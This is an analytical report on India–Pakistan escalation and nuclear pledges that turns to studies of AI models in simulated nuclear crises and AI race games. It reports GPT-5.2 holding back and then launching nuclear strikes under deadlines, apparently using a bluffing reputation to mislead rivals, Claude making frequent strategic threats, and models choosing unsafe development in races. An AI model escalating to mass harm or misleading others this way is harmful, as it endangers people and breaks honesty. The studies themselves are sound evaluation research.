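| 2016, Uri | Militants killed 19 soldiers on 18 September | 10 | Militants' launch pads just across the line | Denied that a raid had happened | India declared the operation over |
| 2019, Balakot | A bomber killed 46 troops on 14 February | 12 | A training camp outside Kashmir, from the air | Sent aircraft across the line next day; captured a pilot | American mediation; Pakistan returned the pilot |
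| 2025, Operation Sindoor | Gunmen killed 26 civilians on 22 April | 15 | Nine militant sites, some in Punjab; later, airfields | Drones, missiles and shelling, including strikes on air bases | Ceasefire on 10 May |

India's strikes have reached deeper into Pakistan, but they have not come sooner. They are "early" only in the sense that India no longer masses its army first, as it did in 2001.

At Kargil, India was recovering its own territory and ordered its aircraft not to cross the Line of Control, even after losing two planes and a helicopter. Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal", but a spokesman said two days later that the secretary had not meant nuclear weapons.

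After the attack on parliament, both countries mobilised until nearly a million soldiers faced each other. Pakistan had less distance to cover and finished first, so India lost its chance to raid and withdraw before Pakistan was ready. Brajesh Mishra, the national security adviser, later said that crossing the border would have meant "an all-out war". India spent about $1.5 billion on the mobilisation and suffered 798 casualties.

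Before 2016, Indian commanders had quietly sent small teams across the Line of Control. After the Uri attack that year, five teams crossed along a front of more than 150 km, and the government announced the raid within hours. Pakistan denied the raid and said artillery had killed two of its soldiers that night. The denial helped end the crisis, because admitting the raid would have put Pakistan's government under pressure to retaliate.

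The Balakot bombing was harder to deny. Pakistani aircraft crossed the Line of Control the next morning, and a Pakistani military spokesman drew attention to a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. Indian and Pakistani officials each told Washington that the other side was preparing its nuclear forces. Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, recalled that it took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war.

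In 2025 India's opening attack lasted 25 minutes. Its military then told Pakistan that it had hit only terrorist sites and would stop unless Pakistan escalated. Pakistan claimed that the attack had killed 31 civilians and that Pakistani forces had shot down five Indian aircraft, which India denied. Three nights of drone and missile attacks followed. On 10 May, after Pakistan struck Indian air bases, India hit nine airfields and three air defence units. Sood finds no nuclear threats from either government during the fighting, although it was more extensive than in 2019.

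The conflict was still dangerous. According to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026), India's former defence chief, General Anil Chauhan, said that an Indian radar-seeking munition may have hit the Kirana Hills nuclear site by accident after failing to find a radar. He also said that India had planned to strike last, so that Pakistan could not finish on a "winning note". If both sides had insisted on striking last, neither could have stopped.

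Fourteen months later, troops exchanged small-arms fire across the line in Rajouri after Indian soldiers noticed suspicious movement, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir*. Kunitsyna (2026), in the Russian outlet Vesti, cites an Indian television report that this was the first major ceasefire violation since Operation Sindoor. The exchange lasted about two hours and did not lead to strikes. In October 2026, Rajnath Singh listed Uri, Pulwama (the 2019 bombing) and Pahalgam (the 2025 shooting) as the attacks that India had answered, according to Open Magazine's *Rajnath Singh warns Pakistan of a bigger strike if terror attacks continue* (2026).

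Which country escalated first depends on who was behind the militants. India blames the Pakistani state, which denies it and called the 2025 attack an Indian false-flag operation. If India is right, Pakistan moved first every time. If only open military action counts, India moved first in 2016, 2019 and 2025, and its first step was larger each time. Pakistan, which is more willing to use nuclear weapons, answered with conventional force or not at all.

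### Does more force mean more nuclear risk?

Two models have opposite implications for a state in India's position. In a 2015 article, Powell added military power to his earlier account of brinkmanship. In this model, a state that brings more force to a dispute is more likely to prevail but also raises the risk that the conflict turns nuclear. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side.

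An invented example shows why a state can benefit from restraint. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and nuclear disaster is worth −4. A small force carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster, and a large one carries a 20 per cent risk. If disaster does not strike, the small force wins 50 per cent of the time and the large one 80 per cent. The state does better with the small force, which has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.275, compared with 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.16 for the large one.

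Powell also derives what strategists call the stability–instability paradox. When extra force raises nuclear risk more sharply, large conflicts become less likely and small ones more likely. Kargil fits both parts of the paradox, since Pakistan risked a limited incursion and India kept its response limited.

Schram drops the assumption that more force always adds risk. In his model, a defender chooses how large a force to prepare, which sets p, its chance of winning a conventional war. A challenger then decides whether to challenge, and the defender decides whether to fight. If they fight, the war continues until one side wins or it turns nuclear through accident or misjudgement.

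Let n be the rate at which the war tends to turn nuclear, and let a/(p(1 − p)) be the rate at which it tends to end conventionally, where a is a constant. The probability that it ends in a nuclear exchange is then

n / (n + a/(p(1 − p))).

The term p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so evenly matched wars last longest. If n and a are both 1, the conventional rate at p = 0.5 is 1/0.25 = 4 and the nuclear risk is 1/5, or 20 per cent. At p = 0.9, the conventional rate is about 11.1 and the nuclear risk is about 8 per cent. The nuclear risk equals n multiplied by the war's expected length, so a war expected to be 60 per cent shorter is also 60 per cent less likely to turn nuclear.

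If the large force in the earlier example ended the war so quickly that the risk was only 2 per cent, it would be worth 0.98 × 0.8 − 0.02 × 4, or about 0.70, and the state would prefer it to the small force.

A modest advantage lowers the risk much less, to about 17 per cent at p = 0.7. The formula is symmetrical. A defender with only a 10 per cent chance of winning loses quickly, so it faces the same 8 per cent risk as one with a 90 per cent chance. Schram finds that when both sides value the prize highly, a greater nuclear danger leads defenders that would have used a large force to use a larger one, and those that would have used a small force to use a smaller one.

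Schram's main historical example is the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. After revolutionaries installed a new government, Soviet leaders considered negotiating but then sent 30,000 troops, who surrounded Budapest and defeated the revolt in eight days. Schram suggests that they used so much force partly to avoid a long crisis that might have drawn in the West. Khrushchev later told his son that the Americans had perhaps not had time to intervene. This remark shows that speed was useful, but it doesn't show that Khrushchev chose it because he feared nuclear war, and Schram acknowledges that there are many reasons to end a revolution quickly.

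Schram also applies the model to India, but not to the Balakot strike. In August 2019 the Indian government ended the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir and sent in 40,000 to 45,000 more soldiers and police. Pakistan protested but did not fight. The deployment may have deterred Pakistan, as Schram suggests, but the government also expected unrest among Kashmiris, so it imposed curfews and cut off communications.

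Neither model fits the cross-border strikes as well. The strikes resemble Schram's quick, decisive actions because India tried to finish before Pakistan could respond. But they were limited, as Powell would expect, and India meant them to punish, not to take or hold anything. Finishing a 25-minute attack does not by itself win a war, and whether the fighting stops then depends on the other side.

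Schram also does not allow for a larger or faster attack raising n, which he leaves to future research. In the numerical example, a defender that raised p from 0.5 to 0.9 would lose the whole benefit if n became about 2.8 times as high. The stray munition at Kirana Hills shows how n could rise, since more weapons flying over more of Pakistan have more chances to hit something that Pakistan regards as part of its nuclear force.

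The same problem arises with Cold Start, a plan for quick, shallow invasions by brigade-sized forces that Indian strategists discussed after 2002. It was meant to avoid another slow mobilisation, and by Schram's reasoning its speed should make it safer. But Narang feared that commanders would hurry politicians into a war, and that Pakistan would respond by keeping its nuclear weapons ready for rapid use. India officially denied adopting Cold Start, but Pakistan used the plan to justify developing battlefield nuclear weapons.

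### Why India stopped holding back

In 2010 Narang judged that Pakistan's posture had taken significant Indian retaliation "off the table". He had good evidence, since India had ruled out crossing the Line of Control in 1999 and held back in 2002 and 2008, partly for fear of nuclear escalation. In *ISSF Roundtable 7 17*, a later H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of his book, he repeated that the posture "seems to work and successfully deter conventional conflict". India's strikes since 2016 have made that judgement out of date, though not completely. India has bombed Pakistan but has not invaded it, and Pakistan's nuclear threat was meant mainly to deter an invasion.

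India's conventional strength helps explain why it can strike at all. Sood argues that India can meet most threats with conventional forces and needs nuclear weapons only because its rivals have them, whereas Pakistan sees nuclear weapons as compensation for its weaker army. But India was already the stronger side in 2001 and 2008, when it did not strike.

Domestic politics changed more. Narendra Modi came to power in 2014 promising a tougher foreign policy, and Sood thinks the approaching election in 2019 pushed him towards an air strike. Yet the Congress-led government that held back after Mumbai also faced an election within months and did not want to look weak, and the government that held back in 2002 was led by Modi's own party. Neither an election nor a nationalist government was enough by itself to bring about a strike, although Modi's wish to appear bolder than his predecessors may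 have been.

The options the armed forces could offer him also mattered. Some of the officials Sood spoke to believed that in 2008 India could not have hit the militants' headquarters and leaders without killing bystanders. Before Uri, the northern army commander had trained special teams and chosen targets in case the government wanted a raid. By 2025 India also had cruise missiles and guided bombs that its pilots could release from their own airspace. Better weapons help explain why later attacks reached further, though not the 2016 raid, which soldiers carried out on foot. This also fits Powell's model, in which a state that can do more damage for the same nuclear risk has less reason to limit its force.

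Each crisis also affected the next. Indian planners learned from the 2001–02 mobilisation that waiting gave Pakistan time to prepare. Waiting had become less valuable because Pakistan could mobilise faster, not because India had given up nuclear threats. Pakistan then did not retaliate for India's raid after the Uri attack, and Western governments did not criticise it. After Balakot, Indian officials could point out that Pakistan had replied with aircraft and returned the pilot within three days.

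Three crises are weak evidence that strikes stay limited. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, India and Pakistan would still have had a 73 per cent chance of getting through all three. The governments also drew different lessons. Indian leaders said that Balakot had called Pakistan's nuclear bluff, while Kidwai said that Pakistan's reply had restored stability and prevented a "new normal". If both governments are confident that a firm response works, each has a reason to respond more strongly next time.

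Their recent statements suggest that they do. In October 2026, an Indian diplomat at the United Nations called the 2025 strikes "designed to be non-escalatory" (IANS). Days later, Rajnath Singh promised an even stronger response to any future attack (*Any future terror attack from Pakistan will draw stronger response*, The New Indian Express, 2026), and Pakistan's foreign ministry threatened a forceful reply (*Pakistan condemns Indian defence minister's remarks threatening military aggression*, The Express Tribune, 2026). In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, two Pakistani analysts, Yusuf and Zeb, conclude that the only smart policy is to prevent crises through talks on the underlying disputes. Sood is also pessimistic about managing crises once they start, because the two governments tend not to use their existing channels and need outsiders to help them stop.

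### Can the pledge be shown to matter?

India's no-first-use pledge was in place during all six crises. India held back in the first three and struck across the line in the last three, so the pledge cannot by itself explain the change, though it could have contributed, for example by making India more ready to strike once it had suitable weapons and a willing government.

The no-first-use pledge might encourage early strikes through the mechanism in the two-decision example, where a government that renounces later nuclear threats has less to gain by waiting. But India probably gave up very little by renouncing such threats. A threat to start a nuclear war over a raid by a few gunmen would hardly be believable, and Sood notes that India never intended its nuclear weapons to deter terrorists. Without the pledge, India would have had much the same reasons to strike. Sood's account of the deliberations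 after Uri lists diplomatic isolation, withdrawal from a water treaty and several kinds of raid, but it mentions no official who argued for striking because nuclear threats were unavailable.

The pledge might instead make conventional strikes safer. If Pakistan's leaders trust that India won't launch a nuclear attack first, they have less reason to use their own nuclear weapons early, and India can risk a larger conventional attack. But in 2019 Pakistan's army chief told the US national security adviser that India had been the first to deploy nuclear weapons. He may have said so to bring the Americans in, as Pakistan had tried to do in earlier crises, so the claim does not prove that he distrusted the pledge, but it makes it hard to argue that the pledge reassured him.

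India's behaviour towards China is further evidence against a strong effect. India's pledge also covers China, which has made a similar one. When the two armies clashed over their Himalayan border in 2020, India reinforced its positions but did not launch strikes into China. The two rivalries differ in more than one way, since China is the stronger power there and does not sponsor terrorist attacks on Indians. Still, the comparison suggests that the pledge does not lead to early strikes unless the opponent is weaker and Indian leaders feel they must respond to a provocation.

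India's conventional strength may explain both its no-first-use pledge and its early strikes, even if neither caused the other. A country that expects to win a conventional war, or at least avoid losing one, can more safely promise not to use nuclear weapons first and can more safely strike first with conventional ones. India has not published minutes of the cabinet meetings before the 2016, 2019 and 2025 strikes, which could help settle the question if they showed ministers weighing what the pledge prevented them from doing later.

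## AI models in a simulated nuclear crisis: restraint until the deadline

Simulated crises between AI models leave a fuller record than real ones because each decision comes with a written rationale. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline but used nuclear weapons in every game that had one.

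### How the games worked

The other two models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played each other six times and each model played itself once, producing 329 turns and about 780,000 words of reasoning. The two fictional states resembled the superpowers around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and the weaker conventional forces, while Beta had 347 warheads and 140 army divisions.

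On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could respond to the other's choice until the next turn.

The models chose from 30 actions adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder. Payne gave each action a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions. Conventional actions go up to 100, nuclear signalling starts at 125 and tactical nuclear use starts at 450. A strategic nuclear threat against the rival's major cities is 850.

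The side that takes the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins outright. A strategic threat counts as only 350 until someone has used a nuclear weapon. Any action at the nuclear level has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raises the action by one to three rungs. The rival sees the result but does not learn that it was unintended.

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models were told that the game would end after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and that whoever held more territory then would win.

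### What the deadline changed

GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 without a deadline, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline it was 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. Its use of tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17 per cent of games, which is one in six, to all eight. (A model's game against itself counts twice in these figures but not in the win totals.)

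| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic threat or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 | 64% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 | 86% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 | 79% | 29% |

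Under a deadline, GPT-5.2 was on average about as aggressive as its rivals, but it sometimes escalated very late and in very large steps. In one 20-turn game against Gemini, it chose a conventional assault (80) on turn 18 and a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes (725) on turn 19, a jump of nine rungs.

According to GPT-5.2's rationale on the last turn of another game, the model was behind and there was "no future turn to recover". The deadline had made waiting less valuable to it. Suppose that winning is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −4, and acting wins three times in four if it does not cause a catastrophe. A player that expects 0.5 from waiting has a risk limit of about 5 per cent. If waiting means certain defeat, worth 0, the limit rises to about 16 per cent, although catastrophe is as bad as before.

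GPT-5.2 escalated because of the deadline, whereas the cause in the two-decision example was a renounced threat. Its earlier restraint may still have contributed by putting it behind its opponent, since a player that is behind on the last turn has more reason to gamble than one that is level. Under the scoring, restraint almost always has this effect, because the side that takes the milder action loses ground.

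### How rivals read the restraint

Each model could see its rival's last five turns and any major breaches of the rival's stated intentions, so a reputation had to form within a single game. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats in the tournament, about seven times as many as Claude. It often failed to carry them out and soon gained a reputation for bluffing. In one game without a deadline, Claude described its opponents as "systematic bluffers" in its assessment. Rivals could escalate against GPT-5.2 and expect it not to escalate in return.

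That expectation could be badly wrong under a deadline. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points and read GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking". Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat and won outright. In the other game, before the strikes on turn 19, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional effort, citing GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it announced. In a third game, Gemini noted that this "crying wolf" might hide a real strike but still predicted only a threat.

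Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation, but leaves open whether it did so intentionally. In the rationales he quotes for its late attacks, the model refers to the approaching defeat and never mentions having held back earlier to mislead its rival. In *Shall we play a game?*, a shorter account for King's College London, Payne (2026) quotes another rationale, in which the model describes the risk as "high but rational under existential stakes".

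These games are the clearest evidence so far of restraint emboldening a rival, because the rivals forecast that GPT-5.2 would hold back. But restraint did not always lead to a sudden attack. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, all but one. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, where neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. That game had no deadline, so it cannot show whether two restrained players would also have held back as time ran out.

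### Wars by accident

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of the accident rule. On turn 19 against Gemini, it chose strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into an attack on the capital and population centres. In the other game, it chose a final nuclear warning (950) on turn 5 of 15, well before the end, and an accident raised it to 1,000. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on turn 4 of a game in the same scenario.

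*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the accident rule because accidents could only make actions more violent. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, and Payne counts the resulting actions in the models' totals. This inflates the figures for GPT-5.2, but not enough to explain its change. GPT-5.2's peak in all eight deadline games can be worked out from the ranges Payne gives for each scenario. Replacing the two accidental wars with the actions GPT-5.2 had chosen lowers the median peak from 900 to about 790, still far above 175. Other accidents may have raised the remaining peaks.

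The models also handled accidents badly. None told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited them to consider doing so. Rivals treated accidents as deliberate aggression.

### Did Claude's upper limit encourage threats?

Claude never chose all-out war or reached it by accident, but it made strategic nuclear threats in 64 per cent of its games, far more often than the other two models. It peaked at exactly 850 in nine or ten of its fourteen games (Payne gives both counts). One reason it gave was that such a threat "demonstrates our resolve without actually using strategic weapons". A firm upper limit may therefore have encouraged pressure just below it, because a player that is sure it will stop in time can treat the lower rungs as safe.

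The comparison with the other models does not support this. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war either, but it made strategic threats about half as often. Gemini, which did choose it once, made the fewest. The three models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the limit, and the scoring gave every player a reason to escalate.

Even the lower rungs were not safe, because an accident of two or three rungs would have turned a strategic threat into all-out war. If Claude made one such threat in each of nine games, and accidents of one, two and three rungs were equally likely, the chance that at least one threat would end in all-out war would be between 26 and 61 per cent, depending on the accident rate. Claude's record is therefore partly due to luck, as the LessWrong post also argues. Schelling's climber could likewise slip despite having decided never to jump.

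### The deadline or the scenario?

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) presents the "deadline effect" as one of the study's most policy-relevant findings. But some of the deadlines came with scenarios that pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. In one, the enemy was about to strike and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the regime faced destruction and "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to an intolerable outcome as much as to the deadline.

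The resource scenario is a better test of the deadline's effect because its prompt does not mention nuclear weapons. It describes a contest for rare minerals in which the winner takes everything after 15 turns. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both its games in this scenario. Payne also mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 was warned of an imminent attack but had no enforced deadline, and it de-escalated. Both points suggest that the deadline mattered, although there were only two resource games and Payne gives no figures for the earlier rounds.

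A larger problem for the question of restrained rivals is that Payne did not vary red lines experimentally, for example by comparing the same model with and without a rule against using nuclear weapons. He infers GPT-5.2's restraint from how it played. He suspects the restraint comes from a stage of training in which human raters reward harmless answers, but says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

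GPT-5.2's reluctance to use tactical nuclear weapons was probably not a red line, since the model abandoned it when facing a deadline. It was more consistent in avoiding all-out war. The games therefore show that a cautious player became aggressive when waiting meant defeat, but not that a fixed limit caused the aggression.

### Later tests

All three models have since been superseded, and no later study has repeated the tournament with newer ones. Some have tested parts of it. (AI models have also played technology-race games, as in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).)

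*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) separates the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario. Four models played 320 games under several sets of rules. War broke out in 65 per cent of the ordinary games and in every game that the models knew would last exactly ten periods. Letting the models communicate reduced the rate to 42.5 per cent. A known end makes peace less valuable for any player, because players in the last period have no later cooperation to protect, which also weakens the case for cooperating in earlier periods.

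The deadline effect therefore does not require a restrained player. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, went to war in 96.3 per cent of its games across all the rules, so it had little restraint to lose.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, put nine models in the last round of a fixed contest. Each advised a state that had the only nuclear weapons, so a launch meant certain victory with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent varied how badly the state needed to launch, and ran each version 30 times. These are the launch rates for four of the models, with prompts in English:

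| Model | Losing badly | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 launched even when it would have won anyway, so it abandoned restraint without facing defeat. Claude Opus 4.6 fits the pattern of restraint until defeat much better. In the evenly matched contest, it refused to launch even though launching would have guaranteed a win and conventional pressure might not have.

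Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later version of the model that never chose all-out war in Payne's games, launched in most runs unless it was already winning. The tests are too different to show that the later model is less restrained, because this test removed the danger of retaliation and presented the launch as a move in an academic game. Sonnet's restraint also varied with the language it was told to reason in. Given the same English prompt and a winning position, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese.

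Models look much more cautious when they advise real states on written scenarios. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, a choice between no escalation, conventional threats or force, and nuclear threats or use. The models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use and was among the least forceful models, which is further evidence against the idea that a firm upper limit encourages threats.

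The benchmark tests the effect of higher stakes, though not of deadlines. When the prompt added that the state's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic strike, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or use 4.2 percentage points more often. The change in Payne's games was far larger, which suggests that alarming language alone does not explain it. The answers were also unstable, with all five runs of an escalation prompt agreeing only 43 per cent of the time. A tournament that plays most pairings once per scenario could therefore easily have turned out differently.

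Jensen and colleagues also varied the state the model was advising, the closest any of these studies comes to varying a red line. The models chose nuclear options in 20 per cent of answers for Pakistan and less often for India, which has pledged no first use. This matches the usual expectation that restraint slows escalation, but the models may simply have been following each country's published doctrine.

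In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) doubt that any such game can reveal much about human crises. They point out that models learn from published texts, in which strategists write far more about threats and resolve than about backing down, and governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. This may help explain why no model in Payne's tournament chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Khrushchev, by contrast, withdrew his missiles from Cuba. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is nuclear war, partly because future models will be trained on that writing.

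## Race experiments and models: does the safer competitor fall behind and then take risks?

In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 held back, lost ground and then struck when it was about to lose. Something similar could happen in a race to build a dangerous technology. A careful developer that spends time and money on safety could fall behind a less careful rival, then cut corners to avoid losing.

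The claim that safety work slows development is usually an assumption, and race models build in some slowdown without measuring it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the common term "alignment tax" for the computing power and time that safety work takes away from development. There is more evidence on how people behave once a rival is pulling ahead.

### An experiment with safe and unsafe moves

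Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online participants who each played a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. The player who went further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

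A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out the prize and all the points from the race. The risk was highest, at 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group, for a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and half that for one who had chosen it in half the rounds. The same risks applied to players who tied, but not to losers.

Under these rules the safer player always falls behind, because whoever chooses Unsafe more often wins. If one player chooses Safe for five rounds while the other chooses Unsafe, the safer player takes 5 steps and its rival takes 7.5. The safer player can't close that gap while its rival keeps choosing Unsafe. Even if the two then swapped strategies, it would need five more rounds to draw level, and only about a third of races last that long.

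A player that far behind has little hope of winning but still has a reason to choose Unsafe. Losers cannot suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose can collect the extra 1.4 points a round without risk. In the 90 per cent group, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect only 6.8 points each. A player who starts with Safe and then copies a rival who always chooses Unsafe finishes half a step behind and earns 16.6 points in a nine-round race, with no risk of a setback. So a player who starts carefully, falls behind and then chooses Unsafe may be sensibly collecting points rather than desperately trying to win.

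### What the players did

The results supported neither of the main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered before collecting data. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. Their willingness to take risks, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. But this group had a much larger share of South Africans than the others, and the difference in Unsafe choices was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

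The findings about falling behind come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after these null results. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants and relate each choice to what had happened by the end of the previous round. A positive coefficient means that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe.

| Regression | Rival's last move was Unsafe | Each step ahead in the race |
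|---|---|---|
| Simple version | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p < 0.1) |
| Effects may depend on both players' last moves | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| Same, with the player's first-round choice added | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Different method, preregistered to test risk preferences | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The coefficient on the rival's last move is positive in all four regressions. The estimate of 0.607 implies that a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it 65 per cent of the time if the rival had just done so. The evidence on race position is weaker. Only one of the four regressions shows that players who were ahead were significantly less likely to choose Unsafe, and in the simple version they were slightly more likely to choose it.

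The −0.296 also applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. When a careful player is being overtaken, that player has just chosen Safe and the rival Unsafe, and the same regression gives −0.296 + 0.218 = −0.078 per step, which is close to zero. Being 2.5 steps behind would then raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 55 per cent, a smaller effect than that of the rival's last move. The 0.218 is an imprecise estimate, so position may matter more than this, or not at all. After a player's own Unsafe move, the sign reverses (−0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170), and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

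The paper's title therefore overstates what its regressions support, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that they found associations, not causal effects. Players who readily choose Unsafe also get ahead by doing so, so it is hard to separate the effect of position from the habits that led to it. The evidence is stronger that players answered Unsafe with Unsafe. If so, a careful player may abandon safety as soon as a rival does, even without falling far behind.

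### Language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on *Humans Are More Diverse*, an August 2026 study that had AI models play the same game. It first reran the human regression and got almost identical coefficients. In a separate analysis of the human data, the rival's last move had more than three times as much weight as race position in predicting a player's next choice.

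The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe over the first five rounds. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human average of 56 per cent, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

The researchers also ran races with three to five players, all controlled by the same model. In some of these, the prompt described the company's executive as cautious or bold about risk. The table shows how often the models chose Unsafe when they were in first place (including ties) and when they were in last place.

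| Model | Description in the prompt | Leading | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | None | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano | Cautious | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano | Bold | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | None | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Cautious | 3% | 0% (9 decisions) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Bold | 99% | 100% (18 decisions) |

Without a description, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last, as the chain predicts, but with a bold description it took more risks when it was leading. The study suggests this reversal comes from selection, because a player that often chooses Unsafe tends to become the leader. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's risk-taking.

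In these experiments, the cautious descriptions come closest to assigned restraint. With a cautious description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe twice as often when it was last, but still chose Safe 88 per cent of the time. The model therefore mostly followed the instruction to be cautious even when it fell behind, at least in a game where it had little at stake.

It is unclear how well the models followed the race, which they had to do in order to respond to being behind. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the game only 22 per cent of the time. The researchers did not report this test for the other models, and they describe all their findings as exploratory.

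### When a laggard gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a state that is behind would deploy a technology before it is safe. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck. Each can wait, or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. A more capable version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. With more knowledge, a state can deploy the same capability at less risk, and at the highest level of knowledge it can win with no risk.

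Winning is worth 0, disaster −1 and losing −e, where e, called enmity, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad it would be for the rival to win. Putting these payoffs into the formula from the province dispute gives a risk limit of (0 + e)/(0 + 1), which is e.

Suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 per cent chance of losing anyway. Deploying therefore changes the outcome half the time, and one in five of those changes is a disaster, so the laggard should deploy if e is above 0.2. If its chance of winning were only 10 per cent, with the same risk of disaster, half of the changed outcomes would be disasters, and it should deploy only if e were above 0.5.

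In the full model, the laggard can also wait and hope to catch up, but its choice still depends on the level of enmity and the quality of its technology. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, the laggard holds back while it is behind, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. If enmity is high and its technology is good enough, the laggard gambles while it is behind. The danger then falls if it catches up, because it can deploy the same capability more safely. The leader may also take more risk to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

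Making a technology safer can tempt a state that is behind in the race to use it. In one modelled example with low enmity, both states deploy the most capable version they can, even when one is behind, if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17 per cent. Just above that level, the state that is behind may choose to wait. Reducing the risk from 18 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

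In this model, the laggard takes risks when its rival's victory would be close to intolerable and the gamble has a fair chance of success. But the laggard is behind because its rival learned faster, not because the laggard was more careful. The model therefore supports the idea that laggards gamble, but it doesn't show that caution makes a state fall behind.

A laggard's response also depends on whether it knows how far behind it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, compare races in which states do and do not know each other's capabilities. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. Overall, races are less dangerous when states know each other's capabilities, unless even a small lead is very likely to decide the winner.

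A careful state that learns it is far behind may therefore give up, which is the opposite of what the chain predicts. The two models also seem to disagree about close races. In Stafford and colleagues' model, these can be safer than uneven races when enmity is high. Part of the reason is probably that in their model a state that catches up has also learned to deploy its technology more safely.

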